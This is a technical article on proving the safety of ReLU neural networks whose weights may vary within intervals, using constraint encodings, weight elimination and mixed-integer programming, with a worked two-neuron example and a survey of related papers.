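# Verifying neural networks whose weights may vary within fixed bounds, by constraint satisfiability

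## Families of networks with uncertain weights, and what it means for all of them to be safe

A neural network computes an output from an input using weights and biases set by training. Neural network verification means proving properties of this computation, for example that no slight change to a photograph of a stop sign will change a classifier's answer. Most of this work fixes the weights and lets the input vary. Verification under weight uncertainty lets each weight differ from its trained value by up to a known amount. This allows infinitely many networks, and a proof of safety must cover all of them. One way to prove safety is to write constraints that describe an unsafe network, then show that they have no solution.

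### Why weights change

Radiation or an attacker can flip bits in the memory that stores a network's weights. The technique in *GPUHammer* (2025) flips bits in the memory of NVIDIA graphics cards and cuts model accuracy by up to 80%. Weight errors are more constant in analog compute-in-memory chips, which store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device and multiply by passing current through it. This saves the energy of moving weights between memory and processor, but the devices never hold exactly the intended conductance. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) lists programming noise, read noise and drift over time as sources of error. In the paper's simulation of one such memory, the accuracy of the language model Phi-4 fell from 74.4% to 27.0% within a day of programming, though part of that loss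 comes from the low-precision converters that read the chip's outputs.

Other changes are deliberate. Engineers round weights to fewer bits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, and they retrain models on new data. A Bayesian neural network draws its weights from a probability distribution (the posterior) instead of having a single value for each weight.

A proof depends on the change to the weights having a limit. Rounding to the nearest grid point moves no weight by more than half a grid step. Chip makers can impose a limit with write-verify, which programs a device, reads it back and corrects it until the error falls below a threshold. Retraining has no natural limit, but a developer can enforce one. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes a certified region of weights and then projects any proposed update back into it, whatever data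 the update came from.

Some models of hardware noise put no limit on the size of an error. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) treats analog errors as Gaussian, and noise at 5% of weight scale lowers its image classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 56.2%. Because a Gaussian error can be arbitrarily large, a weight will sometimes fall outside any interval chosen for it. If a network has a thousand weights with independent errors, the chance that all of them stay within three standard deviations is only about 7%. A guarantee for the three-standard-deviation intervals would therefore leave out most of the chips.

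Even a tight limit on the weights can allow a large loss of accuracy. In *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, Yan, Hu and Shi (2023) simulated chips on which write-verify held every weight within 0.03 of its target. The image classifier ResNet-18 correctly labels 69.75% of ImageNet photographs with its intended weights, but they found weights within the limit that reduced this to 0.00%.

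### The network and its weight box

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Layer i takes the vector aᵢ₋₁ from the layer before it and computes

zᵢ = Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ  and then  aᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ) = max(0, zᵢ),

where Wᵢ is a matrix of weights and bᵢ a vector of biases. The first layer receives the input, so a₀ = x. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. A neuron's value before this step (an entry of zᵢ) is its pre-activation, and its value afterwards (an entry of aᵢ) is its activation. The last layer usually omits the ReLU, so that the output y can be negative.

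Now collect all the weights and biases into one long vector θ. The nominal network has the vector θ⁰, the weights exactly as trained or, for a Bayesian network, at their means. The weight box of radius ε around it is the set of all vectors θ with

|θₖ − θ⁰ₖ| ≤ ε  for every k.

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, define the family this way, with a single ε for the whole network. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives each parameter its own radius, because a fault is local and one stored number may be more exposed than another. A parameter with radius zero is exact. In both versions the intervals are independent, so the box contains the network with every weight at the top of its interval, the one with every weight at the bottom, and every other combination.

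A very small network is enough to show most of what can go wrong. It has one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(2x),  h₂ = ReLU(x),  y = h₁ − h₂.

Consider a nominal network with first-layer weights 2 and 1, second-layer weights 1 and −1, and biases fixed at zero. For inputs x up to 1, it outputs y = 2x − x = x, so its largest output is 1. If each of the four weights can vary by up to 0.1, we get a family of networks whose first-layer weights lie in [1.9, 2.1] and [0.9, 1.1], and whose second-layer weights lie in [0.9, 1.1] and [−1.1, −0.9]. Changing only the weight 2 to 2.1 gives a member of this family with output 1.1x, which reaches 1.1. If an output of 1.6 or more would be dangerous, we need to determine whether any member of the family can produce one.

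### The safety question and its negation

To ask this about networks in general, one needs two more sets: a set X of allowed inputs and a set U of unsafe outputs. In the small network, X is the interval [0, 1] and U contains every y of at least 1.6. For an image classifier, X might contain one photograph together with all slightly brighter and darker versions of it, and U all the outputs in which a wrong label has the highest score. Write N_θ for the network with weights θ. The family is safe if

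for every θ in the weight box and every x in X, N_θ(x) is not in U.

The negation is

for some θ in the weight box and some x in X, N_θ(x) is in U.

A network that makes the second statement true is an unsafe member. Wurm calls the first statement the certifier's question and its negation the fault-injection attacker's question. Both the weights and the input can vary here, so an input that is harmless to the nominal network may still expose an unsafe member.

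The constraint approach checks whether any network in the family is unsafe. It treats the weights, the input and every pre-activation and activation as unknowns, and lists the constraints that an unsafe run would satisfy: θ lies in the box, x lies in X, each layer's equations hold, and the output lies in U. If an unsafe member existed, the values computed by running it on its bad input would satisfy every constraint. So if the constraints are unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment meets them all, there is no unsafe member. This argument covers all of the infinitely many members without checking them one at a time.

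The constraints may also allow spurious solutions, which correspond to no real network, as long as they allow every real solution. If these looser constraints have no solution, the family is safe, but any solution they do have may be a false alarm.

### Why testing sampled weights is not a proof

An engineer might instead draw a thousand networks from the box at random and test each one. If all of them pass, that is evidence that unsafe networks are rare, but it does not prove that there are none. If one thousandth of the box is unsafe, a thousand independent draws will miss every unsafe network 37% of the time.

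In large networks, the unsafe members can be far rarer than that and far worse than anything in the sample. For example, suppose a neuron has 1,000 incoming activations, all equal to 1, and each weight can be off by up to 0.03. If the errors are independent and uniform, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.5 in magnitude. If every error is 0.03 in the same direction, the sum is 30. The box contains the network with these aligned errors, although random sampling would essentially never find it.

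For each classifier, Yan and colleagues compared the worst accuracy among 100,000 random sets of weights with the accuracy that a directed search could reach by following gradients, as training does, but towards more errors. Both used the same limit of 0.03.

| Classifier and dataset | Nominal accuracy | Worst of 100,000 random members | Found by directed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST digits | 99.12% | 97.34% | 7.35% |
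| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.06% |

The VGG-16 row is the most worrying of the three. The worst network found in a hundred thousand random tests lost five points of accuracy, but the box also contains a network that gets almost everything wrong. Extra computing time does not explain why the search found worse networks than the random tests did. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the search ran for two days and the random tests ran for 231,000 minutes, about 160 days.

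Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap for simulated optical processors in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*. The processors have 32 physical settings, such as the alignment of a lens, each of which can vary within a tolerance. In all 120 models, a search found a device within tolerance whose error was larger than that of any of 1,000 random devices, by a factor of up to 2.71. The random tests supported the claim that a random device has at most a 0.37% chance of being as bad as the one the search found, but they did not establish an upper limit on the error.

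Directed search is a much better way to find unsafe members, and one confirmed unsafe member is enough to show that the family is unsafe. If the search finds none, the family may still be unsafe, because the search can miss the worst members. For example, Yan and colleagues' main search lowered the accuracy of ConvNet, a smaller classifier, to 4.27%, but a faster, rougher version of the search then lowered it to 1.51%, so the first figure was not the true worst case.

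Such extreme members may almost never occur, as Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept in *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*. For practical design they prefer a percentile, the accuracy that all but the worst 1% of chips achieve. That seems reasonable for a photo app, but less so where many copies are in use. Lechner and colleagues give the example of a 99.9% safety guarantee for a car that sells by the million. A percentile also gives little assurance when an attacker picks the fault, since the attacker has no reason to pick at random.

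### What existing verifiers do

In ordinary input verification, the weights are constants, and the only unknowns are the input and the values computed from it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the rules of the field's annual contest. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers state the property as a definition of a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that this definition is unsatisfiable. This is the same logic as above, with the weight box shrunk to a single point. Constant weights make the work much easier because a pre-activation such as 2x is linear in the unknown x. The only complication is the ReLU, which splits into two linear cases depending on whether the pre-activation is positive. If the weight can vary too, 2x becomes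 wx, a product of two unknowns. As Wurm points out, one therefore cannot simply add the weights as extra variables to the existing encodings, which are built for linear constraints. *NNV3* (2026), a paper on one of the tools in the contest, notes that most earlier work assumes fixed weights.

A verifier is sound if it never reports an unsafe family as safe, and complete if it always reaches an answer, safe or unsafe. Completeness matters because a verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. Still, a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, and the contest's scoring reflects this. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Completeness can also depend on having enough time. PyRAT's developers describe the tool, which took third place in 2025, as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time", but the time limits for all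 the problems in a benchmark may add up to no more than six hours.

The simplest sound method is interval propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, and ignores how the neurons depend on each other. It also works with varying weights, because the product of a weight in one interval and an activation in another lies between the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. Adding up the lower and upper bounds separately over all incoming connections, along with the bias, gives bounds on the pre-activation. Applying ReLU to both gives bounds on the activation.

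In the small network, the first weight lies in [1.9, 2.1] and x in [0, 1], so h₁ lies in [0, 2.1]. Similarly, h₂ lies in [0, 1.1]. The second layer multiplies h₁ by at most 1.1, giving at most 2.31, and h₂ by a weight between −1.1 and −0.9, giving a value between −1.21 and 0. The method therefore bounds y between −1.21 and 2.31. These bounds hold for every member of the family, but 2.31 is above 1.6, so they don't show whether the family is safe.

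Most of the looseness would remain if the weights were fixed. For the nominal network, interval propagation gives y a range of −1 to 2, but the true range is 0 to 1. The upper bound combines the largest value of h₁, which occurs only at x = 1, with the smallest value of h₂, which occurs only at x = 0, so no single input produces both. Determining whether y can reach 1.6 requires constraints that give x the same value in both neurons.

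## Writing an unsafe network as a solution to constraints on its activations

The simplest way to give x the same value in both neurons is to write down the network's equations and solve them together. In the small network, let w₁ and w₂ be the first-layer weights, v₁ and v₂ the second-layer weights, and p and q the two pre-activations. An unsafe run has to satisfy

p = w₁x,  q = w₂x,

h₁ = ReLU(p),  h₂ = ReLU(q),

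y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂,

along with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, y ≥ 1.6 and the interval for each weight.

These constraints describe the family exactly, but they are hard to solve because they contain products of unknowns, which get longer with each layer. When both neurons are active, y = v₁w₁x + v₂w₂x, so each term already contains three unknowns, and every extra layer would add one more. Removing the ReLUs would not remove these products because, as Wurm observes, the network would still be a polynomial in the unknowns. There are also many products, since each weight adds one and two successive layers of 50 neurons have 2,500 weights between them.

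Lechner and colleagues avoid the products by weight elimination, which removes the weights from the unknowns and replaces them with linear bounds on each pre-activation. The remaining unknowns are the input, the pre-activations, the activations and the output. Weight elimination is exact for an ordinary feed-forward network.

### Eliminating a single weight

Take the equation p = w₁x, where w₁ lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and x is not negative. Whatever the weight is, p must satisfy

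1.9x ≤ p ≤ 2.1x.

Both inequalities are linear, since 1.9 and 2.1 are constants. Suppose x and p satisfy them. If x is positive, then p/x lies between 1.9 and 2.1, so p/x is a permitted weight that produces p from x. If x is zero, p must be zero, and any permitted weight works. So the two inequalities hold exactly when some permitted weight produces p from x, and we can drop w₁ from the problem and recover it afterwards by division.

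When x is nonnegative, the possible pairs (x, p), plotted as points in a plane, fill a wedge between two lines through the origin with slopes 1.9 and 2.1. The wedge is convex, and two linear inequalities describe it. If x could also be negative, a second wedge on the other side of the origin would turn the region into a bow tie. No set of linear inequalities describes a bow tie exactly, so the two sides would need separate cases.

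A verifier that ignores the sign of an input when bounding a neuron's pre-activation can "prove" an unsafe family of networks safe. Suppose a neuron has one input equal to −1, a weight between −1.1 and −0.9, and a bias of exactly zero. Its pre-activation z then lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Multiplying the input by the smallest weight to get the lower bound and by the largest weight to get the upper bound would instead require z ≥ 1.1 and z ≤ 0.9. No z satisfies both, so the whole constraint system is unsatisfiable whatever the unsafe outputs are.

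### The constraint system for a whole network

For a network with L layers, write Wᵢ⁰ and bᵢ⁰ for the nominal weights and biases of layer i. Adding or subtracting ε from a matrix or vector means doing so to every entry. The last layer has no ReLU, so the output y is the last pre-activation, z_L. In this notation the system of Lechner and colleagues begins with the input and output conditions:

x ∈ X and y ∈ U.

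The ReLU equations then connect the two values of each hidden neuron:

aᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ)  for i = 1, …, L − 1.

Two inequalities connect each hidden layer to the next layer:

(Wᵢ⁰ − ε)aᵢ₋₁ + (bᵢ⁰ − ε) ≤ zᵢ ≤ (Wᵢ⁰ + ε)aᵢ₋₁ + (bᵢ⁰ + ε)  for i = 2, …, L.

This is the same wedge as before, but with many incoming activations instead of one. The activations in aᵢ₋₁ are ReLU outputs, so they cannot be negative. The smallest weights therefore always give the smallest pre-activation, and the largest weights give the largest.

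An input can have either sign, so the first layer needs more care. The system splits x into a positive part and a negative part:

x⁺ = ReLU(x) and x⁻ = −ReLU(−x).

For example, if x = (3, −2), then x⁺ = (3, 0) and x⁻ = (0, −2). The two parts add up to x, and at most one of them is nonzero in each position. The bounds on the first layer are

(W₁⁰ − ε)x⁺ + (W₁⁰ + ε)x⁻ + (b₁⁰ − ε) ≤ z₁,

z₁ ≤ (W₁⁰ + ε)x⁺ + (W₁⁰ − ε)x⁻ + (b₁⁰ + ε).

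A negative input reverses the roles of the weights. With an input of −2 and a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the larger weight gives −2.2, the lowest possible product. (Anyone implementing the system from the paper should know that the upper bound in its main text has a misprint, the undefined symbol x₀ᵒᵘᵗ where x⁺ belongs. The proof in the appendix has the correct form.)

The small network is simpler than the general case, because x is never negative and the biases are exactly zero. Its two encodings look like this:

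| Part of the network | Weights as unknowns | Weights eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | p = w₁x, 1.9 ≤ w₁ ≤ 2.1 | 1.9x ≤ p ≤ 2.1x |
| Second hidden neuron | q = w₂x, 0.9 ≤ w₂ ≤ 1.1 | 0.9x ≤ q ≤ 1.1x |
| ReLU | h₁ = ReLU(p), h₂ = ReLU(q) | the same |
| Output | y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂, 0.9 ≤ v₁ ≤ 1.1, −1.1 ≤ v₂ ≤ −0.9 | 0.9h₁ − 1.1h₂ ≤ y ≤ 1.1h₁ − 0.9h₂ |
| Allowed inputs, unsafe outputs | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, y ≥ 1.6 | the same |

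If linear constraints describe X and U, the ReLU equations are the only nonlinear part of the new system. Ordinary input verification has the same ReLU equations, and solvers commonly handle each one with a binary variable. Between two layers of 50 neurons, 100 linear inequalities replace 50 equations that contained 2,500 products of weights and activations.

### How far a pre-activation can move

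A shorter way to write the bounds makes them easier to understand. Consider one neuron with incoming values c₁, …, cₙ, nominal weights w₁⁰, …, wₙ⁰ and nominal bias b⁰. Let

z⁰ = w₁⁰c₁ + … + wₙ⁰cₙ + b⁰,

which is the pre-activation that the nominal weights would give for these incoming values. If each weight is off by some amount dₖ and the bias by d, the actual pre-activation z satisfies

z − z⁰ = d₁c₁ + … + dₙcₙ + d.

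None of the errors exceeds ε in size, so the right-hand side is largest when every dₖ equals ε and has the same sign as cₖ, and d equals ε as well. It is smallest when all the errors have the opposite signs. Therefore

|z − z⁰| ≤ ε(1 + |c₁| + … + |cₙ|).

The right-hand side is the neuron's slack. The 1 comes from the bias, which acts like a weight on an incoming value that is always 1. Both pairs of inequalities above reduce to this formula. The absolute values are unnecessary in the hidden layers, and |x| = x⁺ − x⁻ in the first layer.

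With a single radius, the slack depends only on the incoming values, so it is the same for every neuron in a layer, and one sum per layer is enough to write all of that layer's bounds. The earlier neuron with 1,000 incoming activations has a slack of 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 if the bias is exact.

z⁰ is computed by applying the nominal weights to the incoming values of the network under consideration, which may already differ from those in the nominal network. In the small network, suppose x = 1, h₁ = 2.1 and h₂ = 0.9. The nominal output for x = 1 is 1, but here z⁰ for the output neuron is 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2, because the first layer has introduced an error of 0.2. The second layer can then add its own slack of 0.1 × (2.1 + 0.9) = 0.3, which brings the output to 1.5.

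### Why the solutions are exactly the unsafe networks

Theorem 1 of Lechner and colleagues is that every network in the weight box is safe if and only if the constraint system is unsatisfiable. This is easier to prove in the equivalent form that the box contains an unsafe network if and only if the system is satisfiable.

One direction follows from the earlier argument that the values an unsafe member computes on its bad input solve the system. These values also satisfy the new bounds, because each weight and bias is within ε of its nominal value, which keeps each pre-activation within its slack of z⁰.

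In the other direction, we have a solution to the system and need to find weights that produce it. Take any neuron, let s be its slack, and let

t = (z − z⁰) / s.

The constraints ensure that t lies between −1 and 1. It measures how much of the available slack the neuron uses, and in which direction. (If ε is zero there is no slack and nothing to find, because all the weights are nominal.) Now set

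wₖ = wₖ⁰ + tε·sign(cₖ)  and  b = b⁰ + tε,

where sign(cₖ) is 1, −1 or 0 depending on whether cₖ is positive, negative or zero. No weight moves by more than ε, so they all stay in their intervals. With these weights the pre-activation is

z⁰ + tε(|c₁| + … + |cₙ| + 1) = z⁰ + ts = z,

which is the value in the solution.

We do the same for every neuron. Each weight feeds into only one neuron, so the choices never conflict, and together they form one weight vector in the box. Given the input x from the solution, the first layer of the network with these weights produces the same pre-activations as in the solution, and therefore the same activations. The second layer then receives the same incoming values, and so on up to the output. Since the output in the solution is in U, this network is an unsafe member.

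Lechner and colleagues prove the second direction differently. The possible weights of a layer form a connected set, and the pre-activation depends continuously on them. If the lowest weights give a value below the target and the highest give one above it, some weights in between must give the target exactly. This argument works for a single pre-activation but not for a whole layer at once, because in more than one dimension a connected set containing two opposite corners of a square may be just the diagonal between them. The theorem is still correct because each neuron has its own weights, so one can apply the argument to one neuron at a time. If two neurons with the same input shared one weight, their pre-activations would always be equal, and only the diagonal would be possible.

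The theorem holds because hidden activations are nonnegative, which keeps the bounds linear, and because the network uses each weight only once, which lets us choose each neuron's weights independently. Networks that use one stored weight in several places, as convolutions do, lack the second property. The first half of the proof still works for them, so unsatisfiable constraints imply safety, but a solution may not correspond to any allowed choice of weights.

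For networks that have both properties, a solver that always finishes gives a sound and complete verifier. When the answer is "unsafe", it also gives engineers a particular set of weights and an input. They can load the weights, run the network on that input and see the bad output.

### Solving the small network

The constraints in the right-hand column of the table are simple enough to solve by hand. Since x is not negative, neither are p and q, and the ReLUs change nothing: h₁ = p and h₂ = q. So h₁ is at most 2.1x and h₂ is at least 0.9x. Putting these into the upper bound on the output gives

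y ≤ 1.1h₁ − 0.9h₂ ≤ 1.1 × 2.1x − 0.9 × 0.9x = 2.31x − 0.81x = 1.5x.

Since x is at most 1, y is at most 1.5, so the condition y ≥ 1.6 is unsatisfiable and every network in the family is safe. The bound of 1.5 is exact, because the network with weights 2.1, 0.9, 1.1 and −0.9 outputs 1.5 when x = 1.

Interval propagation gave 2.31 because it combined h₁ = 2.1 with h₂ = 0. The constraints force h₂ to be at least 0.9 when h₁ is 2.1, which lowers the bound by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

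Now suppose that any output of 1.4 or more is dangerous. The system becomes satisfiable, and a solver might return

x = 1,  h₁ = 2.08,  h₂ = 0.92,  y = 1.4.

We can compute the weights of an unsafe network from these numbers. The first-layer weights are 2.08/1 = 2.08 and 0.92/1 = 0.92. For the output neuron, z⁰ = 2.08 − 0.92 = 1.16 and the slack is 0.1 × (2.08 + 0.92) = 0.3. The output is 0.24 above z⁰, so t = 0.24/0.3 = 0.8. Both second-layer weights increase by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, to 1.08 and −0.92. As a check, these weights give an output of 1.08 × 2.08 − 0.92 × 0.92 = 2.2464 − 0.8464 = 1.4.

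The same calculation shows that, for any radius ε up to 1, the largest output is (1 + ε)(2 + ε) − (1 − ε)² = 1 + 5ε. The family is therefore safe against y ≥ 1.6 if ε is below 0.12. Interval propagation could not prove this for any radius, because its bound is 2 even when the weights don't vary.

### Unequal radii and negative activations

A single radius is convenient but not necessary. If weight k has radius rₖ and the bias has radius r, the same derivation gives

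|z − z⁰| ≤ r + r₁|c₁| + … + rₙ|cₙ|.

To read off the weights, we move each one by t times its own radius instead of tε. A parameter with radius zero stays fixed, which keeps the small network's biases at zero. If every radius is zero, the system reduces to the usual encoding of a network with fixed weights. The slack may now differ between neurons in the same layer, but it is still linear in the absolute values of the incoming activations.

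This formula is much older than neural network verification. W. Oettli and W. Prager proved it in 1964 for systems of linear equations whose coefficients are known only to lie in intervals. In the form given in *Computing Enclosures of Overdetermined Interval Linear Systems* (2013), the theorem states that a vector x solves Ax = b, for some matrix A and vector b within their intervals, if and only if

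|A_c x − b_c| ≤ A_Δ|x| + b_Δ.

Here A_c and b_c contain the midpoints of the intervals, and A_Δ and b_Δ contain half their widths. In a neural network layer, A corresponds to the weights, x to the incoming activations, and b to the pre-activation minus the bias.

The theorem needs the same condition as the proof above. *On unbounded directions of linear interval parametric systems* (2020) describes the ordinary case as one where each interval parameter appears in only one coefficient. When a parameter appears in several coefficients, the corresponding inequality is necessary but not sufficient, according to *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

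The formula with t finds a neuron's weights from a solution by moving them all by the same fraction of their radii. *A normal form supplement to the Oettli-Prager theorem* later showed that one can instead put every coefficient in an equation at one end of its interval, with at most one exception. In the solution above, we could set v₁ to its maximum of 1.1 and v₂ to about −0.965, which again gives y = 1.4. If a chip designer wants to know which extreme faults are enough to cause a failure, this network may be more informative than one in which every weight is slightly off.

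Activations that can be negative take more computation to handle because the Oettli–Prager condition contains absolute values. For each possible pattern of signs, |x| is linear and the condition becomes a set of linear inequalities, but n values of unknown sign have 2ⁿ patterns. The hidden layers of a ReLU network have only one pattern because their activations are never negative.

Lechner and colleagues write that their method also applies to other piecewise linear functions such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative pre-activations by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. It does, but the hidden-layer inequalities must change first because leaky ReLU activations can be negative. Splitting every hidden layer's activations into positive and negative parts, as the original system does for the input, fixes this. The split adds ReLU equations and is unnecessary where the sign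 is already known, for instance when the inputs are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1.

The split writes each value as the difference of two nonnegative numbers, and its ReLU equations force one of them to be zero. Without these equations, the value 1 could be written as 6 − 5 as well as 1 − 0, and adding 6 and 5 would make its contribution to the slack eleven times too large. The system would still be sound, because it would keep all the real solutions, but it could raise false alarms.

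The proof assumes that each weight can vary within its interval independently of the others. If a developer instead limits the total Euclidean distance between the old and new weights, a box of intervals that contains all the permitted networks also contains some that exceed the limit. A proof that the box is safe still covers every permitted network, but an unsafe network in the box may not be a permitted one.

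### Interval neural networks

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020) eliminated weights in this way before it was done for Bayesian networks. Their paper, *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, defines an interval neural network, whose weights and biases are intervals instead of numbers. They too noticed that treating the weights as variables makes the constraints non-linear, and that one can replace each weight by the ends of its interval. Their encoding has no separate variable for the pre-activation. It requires each activation to be at least zero and at least its lower bound, and also to be either zero or at most its upper bound. They prove that activations satisfy these constraints if and only if a layer of the interval network can produce them.

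However, they use intervals to merge groups of neurons in one large network with fixed weights, not to represent uncertainty. The resulting network is smaller and easier to analyse. A merged neuron replaces several neurons with different weights, so its weights have to be intervals. The smaller network must be able to produce every output of the original, and may also produce others.

To find the interval for a merged weight, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal take the smallest interval that contains the original weights and multiply it by the number of neurons merged at the source of the connection. The merged neuron represents the average of the neurons it replaces, so its outgoing weights must be scaled up by their number. Suppose an input of 1 feeds two neurons through weights of 1, and both feed the output through weights of 1. The output is 2, but if we merge the two neurons and keep weights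 of 1, it falls to 1. In one of their examples, two neurons feed two others through weights of 7, 8, 10 and 11. Merging both pairs gives the weight interval 2 × [7, 11] = [14, 22].

The argument about averages also needs nonnegative activations. If two neurons have activations 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and 2, their total contribution is −1, but their average activation is 0, and no weight on 0 can produce −1. The paper wrongly states this step for all real numbers, but the step still holds where the paper uses it, because it merges only hidden neurons, whose ReLU activations are never negative. The lack of a sign split at the input is a more practical problem. The paper's inequalities use the lower weights for the lower bound in every layer, including the first, so negative inputs can produce the kind of contradiction described earlier. Adding the split, or first shifting the inputs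 so that none are negative, avoids this.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested merging on a network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, taken from ACAS Xu, a set of benchmarks for aircraft collision avoidance. The commercial solver Gurobi did not return an answer for the full network, but it could solve merged versions. When the neurons were merged into more groups, the bounds on the output were tighter but solving took much longer. With only two groups, the upper bound varied by a factor of two between random groupings.

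The encoding is exact when the intervals come from uncertain weights, because every choice of weights within them is a possible network, and so every solution describes a member of the family. When the intervals come from merging, the encoding is only an approximation, because there is only one real network and a solution may describe behaviour that this network never shows.

*Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks* (Jiang, Leofante et al., 2022) uses interval neural networks to represent uncertain weights. A counterfactual explanation shows someone how a different input would have changed a model's decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that a medium credit rating would have got them the loan. If the bank retrains its model while the applicant is improving their rating, the new model may reject them anyway. To guard against this,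 the bank can define a weight box around the current model and check that every network in the box would accept the changed application. Here X contains only the changed application, and an unsafe output is a rejection.

The paper has a small example with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two output scores, where the class with the higher score wins. Each weight can vary by up to 0.1 from its nominal value, and the biases are fixed. The original input (1, 2) belongs to class 1, and changing it to (2.1, 2) moves it to class 0 under the nominal weights. When the weights vary, however, the score for class 0 can be anywhere from −0.031 to 0.592 and the score for class 1 from −0.051 to 0.392. These ranges overlap, so Jiang and colleagues reject (2.1, 2) as an explanation. For (2.6, 2), the lowest possible score for class 0 is 0.126 and the highest for class 1 is 0.106, so every network within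 these bounds puts it in class 0.

Comparing the ranges separately can be too strict, because the two extreme scores may come from different networks. At (2.5, 2), for example, the score for class 0 can be as low as 0.045 and the score for class 1 as high as 0.095, so the input fails the test. Yet no network in the box assigns this input to class 1, because the first hidden neuron is always active there and the second is always inactive. The score for class 0 is therefore at least 0.9 times the first neuron's activation, and the score for class 1 is at most 0.1 times that activation. One can prove that the input is never assigned to class 1 by using "class 1 scores at least as high as class 0" as the unsafe condition in the constraint system, which forces both scores to come from the same network. The paper's experiments avoid this problem because they use a single output and only need to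 know whether it is positive.

The longer paper *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) writes the bounds by adding the radius to, or subtracting it from, each nominal weight and bias, much as Lechner and colleagues do. Neither version splits the inputs by sign. This causes no trouble for the input data in the 2022 experiments, where continuous features are scaled to between 0 and 1 and the others are encoded as zeros and ones.

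The 2022 experiments suggest that the check is useful. Jiang and colleagues generated explanations for a diabetes dataset with a standard method that looks for the closest input with a different classification. All of these explanations worked for the original model, but none still worked after the model was retrained on new data. When they kept searching until each explanation passed the interval test, all of the explanations still worked after retraining. However, the average distance from the original input rose from 0.049 to 0.212, so a person following the advice would have to change roughly four times as much. Retraining moved some weights further than the radius in the test, so the proof did not guarantee that the explanations would still work.

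## Solving the constraints, and the cost beside a check of perturbed inputs

After weight elimination, the main remaining difficulty is the ReLU equations. The small network did not need a solver because both of its hidden neurons were always active. In most networks, some pre-activations can be either positive or negative, and a solver has to consider both cases for each.

### One 0/1 variable per ReLU

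Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Introduce a variable d that must be 0 or 1. Four linear inequalities then replace the equation a = ReLU(z):

a ≥ 0,

a ≥ z,

a ≤ ud,

a ≤ z − l(1 − d).

If d is 1, the fourth inequality becomes a ≤ z. Together with a ≥ z, this gives a = z, and since a ≥ 0, z is not negative. If d is 0, the third inequality becomes a ≤ 0. Together with a ≥ 0, this gives a = 0, and since a ≥ z, z is not positive. In each case the remaining inequality holds because z lies between l and u. So d is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive.

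For example, suppose the input of the small network ranges from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. With a radius of 0.1, the pre-activation p of the first neuron lies between −2.1 and 2.1, and the last two inequalities become h₁ ≤ 2.1d and h₁ ≤ p + 2.1(1 − d). The input now needs the sign split too. Encoding its positive part, x⁺ = ReLU(x), takes one more 0/1 variable, but the negative part needs none because x⁻ = x − x⁺.

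The result is a mixed-integer linear programme (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver usually begins by letting every d take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear programme it can solve quickly. If this looser problem has no solution, the family is safe. Otherwise the solver picks a neuron, tries d = 0 and d = 1 separately, and keeps splitting, abandoning any branch whose linear programme has no solution. With 200 undecided neurons there could be 2²⁰⁰ branches, so the method depends on abandoning most of them early.

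The bounds l and u matter because, while d can be a fraction, the four inequalities allow a to be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l). When z is 0, the activation should be 0, but bounds of −1 and 1 allow it to be 0.5, and bounds of −10 and 10 allow it to be 5. Wide bounds therefore let the solver find many false solutions, which it can only rule out by splitting. Bounds that are too narrow are worse, because if z can exceed u, the constraint a ≤ ud excludes some real runs of the network, and the solver may report an unsafe family as safe.

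### Bounds for neurons whose weights vary

Interval propagation gives valid values for l and u. Activations are never negative, so in the hidden layers we don't need to compare all four products of the endpoints. If the k-th incoming activation lies between αₖ and βₖ, and its weight between wₖ − rₖ and wₖ + rₖ, the largest product is wₖ + rₖ times βₖ when wₖ + rₖ is positive, and times αₖ when it is negative. The smallest product is wₖ − rₖ times αₖ when wₖ − rₖ is positive, and times βₖ when it is negative. Adding the bias to the sum of the largest products gives u, and adding it to the sum of the smallest gives l, as before.

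If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active, so a = z and it needs no 0/1 variable. If u is at most 0, the neuron is always inactive and a = 0. Tighter bounds can settle more neurons in this way, so they are often worth the extra computing time. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes how MIPVerify, a MILP-based verifier for fixed weights, tightens its bounds in three stages. It starts with interval arithmetic, then solves a linear programme for every variable, and finally runs the full MILP on each variable but stops early.

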